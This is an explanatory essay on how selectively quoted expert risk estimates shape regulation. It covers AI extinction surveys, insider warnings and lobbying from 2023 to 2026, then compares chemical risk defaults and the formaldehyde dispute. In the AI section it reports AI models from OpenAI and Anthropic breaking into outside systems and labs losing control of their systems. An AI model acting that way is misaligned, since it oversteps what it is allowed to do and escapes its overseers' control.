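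Sundin objected mainly that only 162 of the 4,271 people had answered, which he called a response rate of 4%. The response rate was 17%. Grace, who led the survey, explains that her team assigns many questions to random subsets of respondents, so a small number of answers to one question doesn't mean that everyone else refused. For a share of 50%, a sample of 162 gives a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162), or about 8 percentage points either way. That ignores any bias from the people who never replied, but the 2023 survey got almost the same result from about four times as many people.

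The evidence only partly shows how the statistic reached legislators, and it doesn't show that it changed a vote. The Center for Humane Technology presented its slides to heads of institutions in Washington and to major media organisations. According to Video Highlight's *The A.I. Dilemma*, the speakers had advised members of Congress. The video's description, preserved in Lifeboat Foundation's *The A.I. Dilemma*, encouraged viewers to call their political representatives and ask for hearings. The New York Times, The Economist, Bloomberg and Politico all ran pieces that cited the survey.

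Holt's wording was accurate and nearly as alarming, so the campaigners gained little by using a stronger version. The stronger version also gave Sundin a reason to dismiss the whole claim as a "factoid", even though most of it was true. People can also misreport the same survey in ways that make the risk sound smaller. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns that a median of 5% doesn't mean that only 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome.

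### Signatures and personal probabilities

In May 2023, the heads of several AI companies joined academics, politicians and others in signing a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Undark, *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*, 2024). The statement gave no probability and proposed no law. Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it, and so could someone who put it at 50%. It was therefore good evidence that people with very different estimates agreed on a priority, but it gave little support to any particular bill.

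An open letter also lists only the people who agree with it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Their signatures are strong evidence that concern reached the top of these companies, but a legislator can't work out what share of employees agreed without knowing how many saw the letter and declined to sign. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* also covers an open letter on the importance of models that anyone can download, so supporters of open models could bring Congress a list of names too.

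Individual experts' probabilities are easier to remember than a distribution. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% chance of extinction, Elon Musk's figure of up to 20%, and a 25% chance from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's outcome is broader than extinction, since things can go really badly without killing everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Undark that he put the chance of AI killing everyone at about 20% and the chance of some sort of catastrophe at about 70%. A campaigner could quote either number as his estimate of AI risk.

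Lawmakers do hear such figures. Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings, describes a witness who told a hearing that estimates of 10–20% were no exaggeration and that the risk could be "a lot higher than 20%" without regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private, hour-long briefing for senators on 16 September 2026 with Hinton, Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. All three have publicly warned about catastrophic risk. A senator who heard only from them would be in much the same position as the regulator who heard only the three highest estimates from the invented panel of ten. But Sanders was open about the subject, and senators could seek other views.

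Campaigners and journalists often explain these probabilities by comparing AI to an aeroplane. Raskin asked NBC's viewers to imagine boarding a plane that half its engineers had doubts about, and Axios imagined Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for its next generation of aircraft. Passengers indeed wouldn't wait for every engineer to agree before refusing to board. But an engineer could base a 10% estimate on tests and crash records, while an AI researcher's 10% may mostly express uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A passenger can also take another flight, whereas a country that gives up advanced AI may have no other way to get its benefits.

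### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and his post had over 110 million views by the next day. He added that many executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but chose sensible-sounding words for the press, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If he is right, these people are more worried than their public statements suggest, but outsiders cannot check.

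Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. He personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He wrote that "the risk from present models is low", but he was worried about superintelligence that might arise once AI systems began improving themselves.

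Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* puts only the high estimate in its headline, though it also quotes the researcher's view that the risk from present models is low. Axios left that view out. A lobbyist could instead leave out the high estimate and truthfully tell a committee that Anthropic's own head of alignment science considers the risk from present models low.

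Hubinger's two judgements are consistent because they are about different systems, and they support different policies. The 10% figure is a reason to consider limits on training much more powerful models, or on using AI to improve AI. His view of present models is a reason to regulate products already on sale less strictly. Quoting only one of the judgements hides which systems he thinks a rule should cover.

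Other reports changed what Hubinger and Coxon had said. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date, though the article attributed the probability correctly. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk up to the end of 2030 would be about 4%. Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly, but he didn't give a figure for 2030. He had also written that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to have a plan. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* dropped "clearly" and said the company was not on a path to finding one.

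Hubinger's estimate deserves more weight than a random stranger's, because he studies this problem inside a company that builds frontier models and may know things that survey respondents don't. But leaders in AI safety tend to give much higher estimates than other AI researchers, so his estimate is a poor guide to what is typical in the field. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton also told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable". Hinton is respected, but his view may not add much independent evidence. Coxon's phrase "could kill us all" is compatible with almost any probability above zero.

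The recent incidents that alarmed Coxon can also be interpreted in different ways. He told Wired that events such as OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face in July had helped persuade him to speak out. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who said the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents". Dinaburg thought better security practices might be a more attainable starting point than alignment. Anthropic first described its own models' break-ins as mainly operational failures, but after finding a fourth case it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Better containment during tests would help under either interpretation, so lawmakers could require it without waiting for experts to agree on the risk of extinction.

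The warnings added urgency to work already under way in Congress. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were already preparing a bill, which Cruz said would address catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Senator Bernie Sanders planned to propose a ban on superintelligence and a pause in AI development. Representative Ro Khanna wanted companies to have new models certified and to face criminal penalties. These measures differ greatly in cost, and legislators can't choose among them on the basis of Hubinger's 10% estimate. A statement from Sanders's office also cited cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged losing control of their systems, and legislators can investigate such cases much more easily than a forecast.

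### The charge that fear serves the industry

Some critics think AI companies emphasize extinction risk out of self-interest. They say it attracts prestige and investment, shifts attention from present dangers to future ones, and encourages rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophes so that discrimination and deepfakes look minor and only the companies seem able to control what they have built. He points out that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 but did not follow it. That September, European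 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

This shows that people who talk about extinction can also favour weak rules, but not that the talk caused the weak rules, since von der Leyen may have been more worried about European competitiveness. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret agreement between executives is unlikely. He finds it more plausible that they noticed how well the story worked and kept using it.

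O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, has better evidence about lobbying. Companies' voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 covered only models more powerful than the best then available, a limit OpenAI had lobbied for. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress that his proposed licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". O'Shaughnessy also warned that requiring a licence before training would make it hard for small businesses and open-source developers to compete. These proposals suited OpenAI, but someone who sincerely thought that present models were safe and future ones dangerous, as Hubinger does, might also exempt the present ones.

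*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* tests the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. For each alleged effect, it examines whether the effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. It finds the causal claims largely unsupported. It argues that technology executives were already influential, and that tobacco and energy executives usually played risks down. In 2024, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks, which a company would be unlikely to do if it wanted to advertise those risks. Politicians also kept working on present harms. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in the same year that he vetoed SB 1047.

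The philosophers' rebuttal works better against the claim of distraction than against the rest of the charge. They don't examine whether licences would burden rivals, and they offer little direct evidence for their claim that ChatGPT caused the investment boom. They treat the veto of SB 1047 as evidence that politicians weren't focused on future dangers, although the legislature had passed the bill. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The philosophers concede there may be some trade-offs between work on present harms and work on future ones.

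Companies' lobbying is a more direct test, because the different versions of the charge predict different behaviour. A company that spread fear to burden its rivals should ask for strict licences, while one that did so to avoid regulation should prefer voluntary commitments. OpenAI has supported both. Google opposed SB 1047, which dealt with the kind of catastrophe that AI companies are accused of emphasising. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to pass national safety rules before it adjourned, according to Gold. Yet OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a political group that favours lighter rules. No single strategy explains all these positions, and they show that a company's warnings about AI are a poor guide to whether it will support a binding law.

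Coxon's case also fits the charge badly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. He also suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on improving AI, which would hurt his former employer. Hubinger still worked there, and he wrote his reply weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. But telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product seems unlikely to help sell shares. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, gave a simpler explanation in a quote published by Common Dreams. He said developers feared the technology but kept building it because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first.

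### How symmetrical the two sides are

Choosing the three highest estimates from a panel of ten is as misleading as choosing the three lowest. Supporters and opponents of regulation may still differ in their resources and in how much damage a wrong decision in their favour would do.

Longterm Wiki's *AI safety newsletter on Big Tech backing super PAC* describes a $100 million political fund opposed to strict rules, Leading the Future, which Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed to influence AI policy in the 2026 elections. Supporters of strict rules have wealthy donors too, including the foundations that fund much AI safety research. A fair comparison would include these donors' campaign spending and separate it from their funding of research that might have reached either conclusion.

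Access to policymakers is more evenly spread. Harris and Raskin advised members of Congress, and Hinton was due to brief senators. Company executives met Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak in 2023, who both later spoke about very powerful AI. In September 2026, leading AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the draft of the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill before the public could read it. The companies have a further advantage because they hold most of the evidence about their unreleased models.

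The cost of a mistake depends heavily on the rule. One example is the hypothetical rule that cuts a $1 trillion harm by a fifth, assuming that one of the two most extreme experts on the panel is right.

| Cost of the rule | Expected loss from adopting it if the true risk is 0.1% | Expected loss from rejecting it if the true risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | $5.8 billion | $94 billion |
| $60 billion | $59.8 billion | $40 billion |

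For the cheaper rule, wrongly trusting the low estimate leads to a loss 16 times as large as wrongly trusting the high one. For the expensive rule, wrongly trusting the high estimate is the worse mistake. So "better safe than sorry" is a good argument for inexpensive safeguards, but it isn't enough to decide whether to pause AI development altogether.

The risk of extinction strengthens the case for caution because extinction is irreversible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a dangerous superintelligence. A government can repeal a pause, but it can't recover the years of medical or economic progress that the pause may have prevented.

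High estimates also deserve a close look because ignoring the highest one can distort the expected harm much more than ignoring the lowest. If a regulator weights ten experts equally, the expected harm depends on their mean probability, which is 11.4% for the invented panel. Leaving out the expert who said 0.1% raises the mean only to 12.6%, but leaving out the one who said 50% lowers it to 7.1%.

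The same arithmetic makes the mean easier to push up than down. An eleventh expert who said 90% would raise it to 18.5%, while one who said zero would lower it only to 10.3%. A regulator therefore has good reason to ask experts with very high estimates how they reached those numbers, and to check who invited those experts.

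## How chemical regulators fix their assumptions before a dispute

Toxicologists studying the same chemical can reach estimates of its danger that differ a hundredfold, so companies and campaigners can each choose experts who support their position. To avoid having to decide whom to believe, chemical regulators write down beforehand what they will assume when the evidence is insufficient, and what evidence would change those assumptions. This protects individual decisions fairly well from selective citation, but it also gives everyone a reason to fight over the assumptions themselves, as the American chemical industry and its critics have done over formaldehyde.

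### Why toxicologists disagree

Toxicologists cannot feed people a suspected poison to find out how much of it causes cancer, as a Project Syndicate commentary on manufactured doubt points out. Instead, they study people who were exposed to it at work or by accident, and they run experiments on animals. Workers' past exposures are often hard to reconstruct. Experimenters can control what the animals receive, but must then guess how similar the animals are to people, since a rat may break a chemical down faster than a person does, or into different substances.

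They also have to guess what small doses do. Experimenters give animals far more of a chemical than people usually encounter, because a small dose would cause too few cancers to notice. If a dose causes one extra cancer per 100,000 animals, an experiment would need about 300,000 animals to have a 95% chance of producing even one, since 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. A standard study has about 50 animals of each sex at each dose. Even the "megamouse" experiment, in which American government scientists gave low doses of known carcinogens to 24,000 mice, would have had only a 21% chance of producing one.

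Toxicologists draw a curve through the high-dose results and extend it to doses they can't test. Several curves may fit the same results but give low-dose risks that differ by orders of magnitude. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on the history of environmental health regulation, describes how American agencies in the 1970s got very different estimates from the same studies because they had chosen different methods. Companies and public interest groups both sued.

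### Defaults written down in advance

In 1983, at Congress's request, the National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, commonly called the Red Book. The report separated risk assessment, estimating how large a risk is, from risk management, deciding what to do about it. It divided assessment into four steps: finding out whether a substance causes harm, how the harm varies with dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and how large the overall risk is.

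Every step of a risk assessment has gaps that data can't fill. The National Academies chapter *Inference Guidelines for Risk Assessment* recommends filling them with guidelines that an agency chooses once and then applies to every chemical. It calls the preferred choice a default option, meaning the one that policy treats as best "in the absence of data to the contrary". For example, an agency might assume by default that a chemical that gives rats benign tumours can also cause malignant ones. The assumption may be false for a particular chemical, but the agency will act on it until someone produces evidence against it.

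The committee also considered guidelines that would list every plausible option without preferring any. It thought an assessment might involve about 40 such choices, and that the resulting range of estimates could be too wide to be useful. If each choice changed the answer by only 20%, all 40 together could change it by a factor of about 1,500 (1.2⁴⁰). Officials could then pick whichever estimate suited them, just as they might cite only the experts who suited them. A later committee of the National Academies also warned in 1994 that, without uniform guidelines, an agency might choose its models according to whether regulating a substance seemed politically feasible.

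Defaults have some appeal for industry too. A company that knows how an agency will interpret a test can decide which tests to run. In 1979 the American Industrial Health Council, a trade group, supported the aim of having all federal agencies assess carcinogens the same way, though it objected strongly to some of the assumptions the agencies chose.

### Dividing by a hundred

For harms other than cancer, regulators usually assume that a small enough dose is safe. They look for the highest dose at which animals show no harmful effect and divide it by uncertainty factors, which allow for what the experiment couldn't show. The result is the reference dose, the amount a person could take in every day for life without appreciable risk:

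reference dose = no-effect dose / (species factor × human variation factor)

If rats show no effect at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, regulators usually divide that dose by 100. This combines a species factor of 10, which allows for people being up to ten times as sensitive as rats, and a human variation factor of 10, which allows for some people being ten times as sensitive as the average person. The result is 0.1 mg/kg/day, or 7 mg a day for a 70 kg adult.

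Both tens are defaults, not measurements of the chemical in question. Regulators often split each into two factors of about three, one for how the body absorbs and breaks down a chemical and one for how tissues respond to it. A company can then replace part of a default with data. If the company shows that people and rats break the chemical down the same way, the species factor falls from 10 to 3 and the reference dose rises to about 0.33.

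Congress put one such factor into law in 1996. Pesticide residues in food must meet a standard of "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" (quoted in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*). Regulators must add a further tenfold margin for children unless reliable data show that a smaller one is safe.

A toxicologist's belief that people are no more sensitive than rats isn't enough to change the reference dose of 0.1, but she can still argue about which study to use. If a second experiment found harm at 10 mg and none at 1 mg, the reference dose would fall to 0.01, so a company has good reason to attack that experiment. The uncertainty factors make the calculation resistant to selective quoting, but they do much less to protect the choice of the dose it starts from.

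### A straight line to zero

Regulators treat most carcinogens differently, because a single damaged cell can in principle grow into a tumour. Evidence that radiation might have no safe dose emerged in the 1950s during the debate over radioactive fallout, and scientists then found signs that the same might be true of chemicals that cause cancer. Regulators' usual default is the linear no-threshold model, in which they assume that the extra risk is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero.

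Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 mg/kg/day of a chemical gives cancer to an extra 10% of rats. The slope of the line is 0.1 / 50, or 0.002 per mg/kg/day. If people respond as rats do, the reference dose of 0.1 mg/kg/day from the earlier example would carry a lifetime risk of 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. To bring the risk down to 1 in 100,000, a regulator would have to limit the dose to 0.005 mg/kg/day, twenty times lower.

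The experiment can't show which limit is right. At 10 mg/kg/day, the straight line predicts cancer in an extra 2% of rats, or one rat in a group of 50. Since some rats get tumours anyway, an experimenter could easily miss the extra case and record 10 mg/kg/day as a dose with no effect.

Under its 2005 cancer guidelines, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assumes that cancer risk falls in a straight line with dose unless there is good evidence of a chemical's mode of action, the series of biological changes through which it causes cancer. That evidence must also give a reason to think the changes don't occur at low doses. Some chemicals, for example, cause tumours only by killing cells, which makes the surviving cells divide faster to replace them. A dose too small to kill cells should then be too small to cause cancer.

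Chloroform, which forms when water companies disinfect water with chlorine, passed this kind of test, but it took a lawsuit for the evidence to displace EPA's default. EPA accepted that the best evidence pointed to a safe threshold, but in 1998 it kept its goal of zero chloroform in drinking water, partly because it wanted to consult its science advisers first. A trade association sued in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Envt'l Protection Agency*. The court held that EPA could not override the best available evidence on the grounds that later evidence might contradict it, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary (2000). EPA later adopted a goal of 70 parts per billion.

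### Rules that fix the trigger or move the burden

Defaults help a regulator estimate a risk, but a law still has to determine what happens next and who must prove what.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who has to produce the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney Clause (US, 1958) | A food additive causes cancer in people or animals at any dose | The company, before sale |
| Proposition 65 (California, 1986) | Exposure to a listed carcinogen with a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in 100,000 | The business, if someone sues |
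| REACH (EU, 2006) | Making or importing at least one tonne of a chemical a year | The company, before sale |
| Benzene decision (US, 1980) | A significant risk to workers | The regulator, before it acts |

Selective quoting has almost no effect on decisions under the Delaney Clause, because the clause leaves regulators so little to judge. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3, which causes tumours in male rats through a hormonal process that the agency said does not occur in humans. The FDA did not think the dye endangered people, but the clause required it to withdraw approval anyway. A good decision rule should also give a different result when the facts change, and a rule like this does badly on that test.

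Better instruments made the Delaney Clause harder to apply. In 1962, Congress allowed farmers to give animals a carcinogenic drug if no residue remained in the meat. Chemists later learned to detect such tiny traces that, as the Red Book's committee noted, no drug ever seemed to be entirely absent. The FDA then proposed to ignore residues with a lifetime cancer risk below one in a million. Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause in 1996, but the clause still covers food additives and colourings.

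Proposition 65, which California voters approved in 1986, requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before exposing them to a chemical on the state's list. A business doesn't have to warn people about a carcinogen if the dose is so low that daily exposure over a lifetime would cause no more than one extra cancer per 100,000 people, but the business has to prove this. The state publishes doses that meet the standard for many chemicals, which saves businesses from hiring toxicologists. For other chemicals, posting a warning is often cheaper than proving that the dose meets the standard, so Californians see warnings in places where the danger is negligible.

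Europe's REACH regulation applies the principle of "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it with safety data, and larger amounts require more tests. REACH is partly an evidence-seeking rule, meaning one designed to produce information about a risk. The duty applies whether or not anyone agrees that the chemical is dangerous, so a company can't avoid the tests by quoting experts who think it harmless. The main weakness is that companies prepare their own files, and officials can check only some of them thoroughly.

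The Benzene decision put the burden of proof on the government. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the workplace limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe, so the limit should be the lowest industry could manage. The Supreme Court overturned the limit in 1980, ruling that OSHA first had to find that the existing risk was significant and that the new limit would reduce it.

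The lead opinion gave a rough idea of what "significant" meant. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not count, while a one-in-a-thousand chance from regularly breathing petrol fumes might well. The justices also let OSHA use cautious assumptions as long as reputable science supported them. OSHA then estimated the risk in numbers and issued the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, nine years after its first attempt. The old limit stayed in force until then, so who bore the burden of proof mattered a great deal to workers.

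Two rulings from 2026 show that the burden of proof still varies from law to law. In August, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld EPA's listing of two "forever chemicals", PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous under the law on cleaning up polluted sites. The judges rejected the argument that EPA had to show a release would cause harm and held that it was enough that a release might, according to Stinson's *Unanimous DC Circuit Ruling Keeps PFOA and PFOS Forever Chemicals Within CERCLA's Reach*. Jaffe (2026), in *EPA Still Has Authority to Regulate in the Face of Uncertainty*, traces this principle to a ruling from fifty years earlier.

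In September, a different appeals court threw out EPA's limits on the solvent methylene chloride and the finding of unreasonable risk behind them. The Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals, requires "substantial evidence". *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) explains that this standard is stricter than the usual one for federal agencies, and that EPA can't dismiss information in its files without a robust justification. A company fighting a rule under this law therefore gains more from a dissenting study than it would under the clean-up law.

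### Strength of evidence and size of risk

Many of these rules depend on someone deciding whether a substance causes cancer. The best-known body that decides this is the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), which has published reviews by international panels since 1971. IARC puts substances in Group 1 if they cause cancer in humans, 2A if they probably do, 2B if they possibly do, and 3 if the evidence is too poor to tell.

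These groups rank the strength of the evidence that a substance causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in Group 1 because the evidence for both is convincing. Smoking makes lung cancer roughly 15 to 30 times as likely, while eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%. A newspaper could truthfully report that bacon is in the same category as cigarettes, and most readers would wrongly conclude that the two are similarly dangerous.

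California adds substances to its Proposition 65 list partly on the basis of IARC's findings, so that the state doesn't have to judge between disagreeing experts itself. This did not keep expert disagreement out of the dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate. IARC put glyphosate in Group 2A in 2015, and California listed it two years later, but EPA had concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. In 2023 a federal appeals court blocked the warnings on free speech grounds, ruling that the state could not force companies to convey a scientifically controversial message.

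### How hard it should be to leave a default

Regulators need a way to set a default aside, since some chemicals are exceptions. In 1979 a group of four federal agencies published guidelines that counted benign tumours as evidence of cancer risk unless there was "definitive evidence" otherwise, but did not define that phrase. OSHA set much stricter conditions in its own 1980 cancer policy. It would consider the argument that a chemical caused only benign tumours if there were at least two good studies in each of two species, if each study had lasted the animals' whole lives, and if a qualified pathologist had personally examined every slide.

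OSHA had a good reason to be strict. It had completed only seven sets of rules in nine years, which it blamed on having to reargue the same scientific questions for each chemical. It made its policy a binding regulation so that companies couldn't reopen those questions. But Dow Chemical complained that OSHA might then ignore the latest science. The fight over the policy took three years and filled more than 250,000 pages. By 1983 OSHA had not used the policy to assess a single chemical, and its new leaders were reconsidering all of it.

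The Red Book's committee preferred more flexible guidelines, with regular reviews and room for convincing new evidence, and accepted that they would be less predictable. But somebody has to decide what counts as convincing. If the criteria for setting aside an assumption are vague, each side can bring its own experts to argue about whether a chemical meets them.

### Formaldehyde

Manufacturers use formaldehyde in wood products, plastics, glues and paints. EPA assessed it through the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), a programme that estimated how dangerous individual chemicals were so that the rest of the agency could use the figures. According to the American Council on Science and Health's *Formaldehyde Breaks Free from the Shackles of IRIS*, IRIS issued a draft in 2010 and completed a new one in 2017. EPA suspended the new draft in 2018 and revived it in 2021. The American Chemistry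 Council, the industry's main trade group, sued over the peer review in July 2023, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA's Formaldehyde U-Turn Sparks Battle Over Science and Safety*.

IRIS finished its assessment in August 2024 and concluded that breathing formaldehyde can cause myeloid leukaemia and two cancers of the nose and throat area, according to AIHA's *EPA Releases Toxicological Review of Formaldehyde* (2024). IRIS also judged that lifetime exposure to 7 micrograms per cubic metre of air is unlikely to cause other harms. For cancer, it assumed that risk falls in a straight line to zero as exposure falls to zero. EPA relied on these figures a few months later when it found that formaldehyde posed an unreasonable risk to workers and consumers.

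In December 2025, under a new administration, EPA proposed to drop both IRIS figures. Its *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) starts from experiments in which volunteers breathed formaldehyde and reported eye and nose irritation. It assumes that any concentration too low to irritate is also too low to cause cancer.

| | Evaluation of December 2024 | Draft of December 2025 |
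|---|---|---|
| Starting concentration from the volunteer studies | 0.5 parts per million | 0.3 parts per million |
| Factor for differences between people | 3 | 1 |
| Resulting short-term level | 0.17 parts per million | 0.3 parts per million |
| Cancer estimate | Straight line to zero | None, because the short-term level is assumed to protect against cancer |

The level that EPA treats as safe rose by 80%. The starting concentration fell, which alone would have lowered that level, but the factor for human differences fell by more. The California Attorney General objected that the draft almost doubled the short-term level. The change for long-term exposure is much larger. A concentration of 0.3 parts per million is about 370 micrograms per cubic metre, roughly 53 times the IRIS level for lifelong exposure.

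The case for a threshold is serious, and the same kind of case succeeded for chloroform. On this view, formaldehyde causes nasal cancer by damaging the tissue it touches, which then grows back too fast. Rats show this rapid growth at about 2 parts per million but not at 1. Health Canada and WHO had reached similar conclusions years earlier. In 2024, EPA's chemicals committee judged that most of the information it considered also favoured a threshold, and it advised against using the IRIS cancer figure.

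The leukaemia finding is harder to fit into this account, because leukaemia starts in the bone marrow, far from the nose. The committee answered that inhaled formaldehyde barely travels beyond the tissue it first touches. IRIS had nevertheless concluded from evidence in exposed people that formaldehyde causes leukaemia. If IRIS was right, an exposure level low enough to prevent irritation may not prevent every cancer.

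The smaller factor for human differences is also questionable. EPA's committee had suggested either 1 or 3, so two administrations could follow its advice and choose different numbers. A separate board on human studies thought no factor was needed. WHO also treats formaldehyde as having a threshold, but it divided its starting concentration by five. Its guideline of 100 micrograms per cubic metre is less than a third of EPA's proposed level. OEHHA (2026), California's office for assessing health hazards, objected to removing the factor when the human data were so limited. It also called the threshold approach inconsistent with EPA's own cancer guidelines.

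EPA's notice is also inconsistent. The text states that none of the volunteer studies found effects from a constant concentration of 0.5 parts per million or less, but a table records that volunteers in one of the four studies reported discomfort at 0.24 and 0.4 parts per million after the first two hours. This weakens the claim that 0.3 parts per million needs no further margin, though it doesn't prove that 0.3 is unsafe, since mild discomfort is much less serious than cancer.

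Both sides can quote the National Academies' review. In its notice, EPA quotes the panel's criticism of how IRIS had handled one study and points out that the panel did not assess the hazard independently. But the panel concluded overall in 2023 that the evidence IRIS had identified supported IRIS's findings. EPA (2025) said that the new draft needed no further peer review because it followed earlier reviewers' recommendations. Those reviewers had not seen the new calculation, though, and another review would have been an easy way to find out whether they agreed with it.

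Under the draft, EPA still considers formaldehyde's risk unreasonable. It drops inhalation from that finding for workers in only five uses, and skin contact still counts in those. The larger effect may be on other chemicals. PRHE, a research programme at the University of California, San Francisco, wrote that EPA had never before taken a threshold approach to cancer under the amended toxic substances law. Lawyers in the National Law Review called the draft a "sea-change" from EPA's habit of defaulting to IRIS figures. An industry panel welcomed the draft, arguing in Woodworking Network's *EPA releases updated draft risk calculation for Formaldehyde* that the earlier evaluation could have led to needlessly strict rules.

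The public comment period closed on 2 February 2026. EPA convened a panel of small businesses on 13 July to advise on a rule, but as of 25 September its *SBAR Panel* (2026) page listed no proposed rule.

### Changing the rules for evidence

An interested party can also try to change the standards that all scientific evidence must meet. The Data Quality Act, a few lines that Congress added to a spending bill in 2000, lets people ask a federal agency to correct information it has published. Tobacco companies that had fought EPA's findings on secondhand smoke helped promote the idea. In 2017 Denka, which made synthetic rubber in Louisiana, used the act to challenge the IRIS cancer figure for chloroprene. It objected, among other things, to the default assumption that people are as sensitive as the most sensitive mice. EPA rejected the request. The act remains law, but courts have generally refused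 to let people sue under it, so companies can demand an answer but have little power to force a change.

President Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, of 23 May 2025, goes further. Few scientists would dispute its requirements that federal science be reproducible, open about uncertainty and subject to unbiased peer review. But it also directs agencies to avoid "overly precautionary" assumptions unless the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent, and it puts political appointees in charge of alleged violations. Cautious defaults are deliberately precautionary, and the order doesn't define "overly". EPA cited the order as a reason for reconsidering the IRIS figures for formaldehyde.

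Another order issued the same day directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear no-threshold model for radiation. The commission had rejected petitions to abandon that model as recently as 2021. NRDC's *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026), a brief by an environmental group that opposes these changes, reports that the commission has since proposed to drop its requirement to keep radiation as low as reasonably achievable. According to the brief, the commission also acknowledged that it couldn't refute the evidence against a safe threshold. If that account is right, the commission proposed to change its default without the kind of evidence that such a change is supposed to require.

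IRIS has lost most of its role. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* reports that EPA's deputy administrator told staff in an internal memo to stop using IRIS assessments and have the agency's policy offices do the work instead. In August 2026, *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) reported that EPA's latest air pollution data lacked the cancer risk estimates that communities had used for decades to hold polluters to account.

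Slowness was one of IRIS's worst faults. Its assessment of ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, took from 1998 to 2016, as the D.C. Circuit (2024) noted in a case about whether EPA should have relied on it. A programme that slow leaves regulators without a figure for many other chemicals. Yet moving assessments into the offices that write the rules weakens the separation between science and policy that agencies had built after the Red Book. An office could choose lenient or strict assumptions to match the rule it wants.

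### Whether cautious defaults hide policy

Industry groups have long complained that cautious defaults exaggerate risks and are political choices presented as science. They are partly right about exaggeration. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, points out that EPA defines its standard cancer figure as an upper bound. The true risk is probably lower, and for some chemicals it could be zero.

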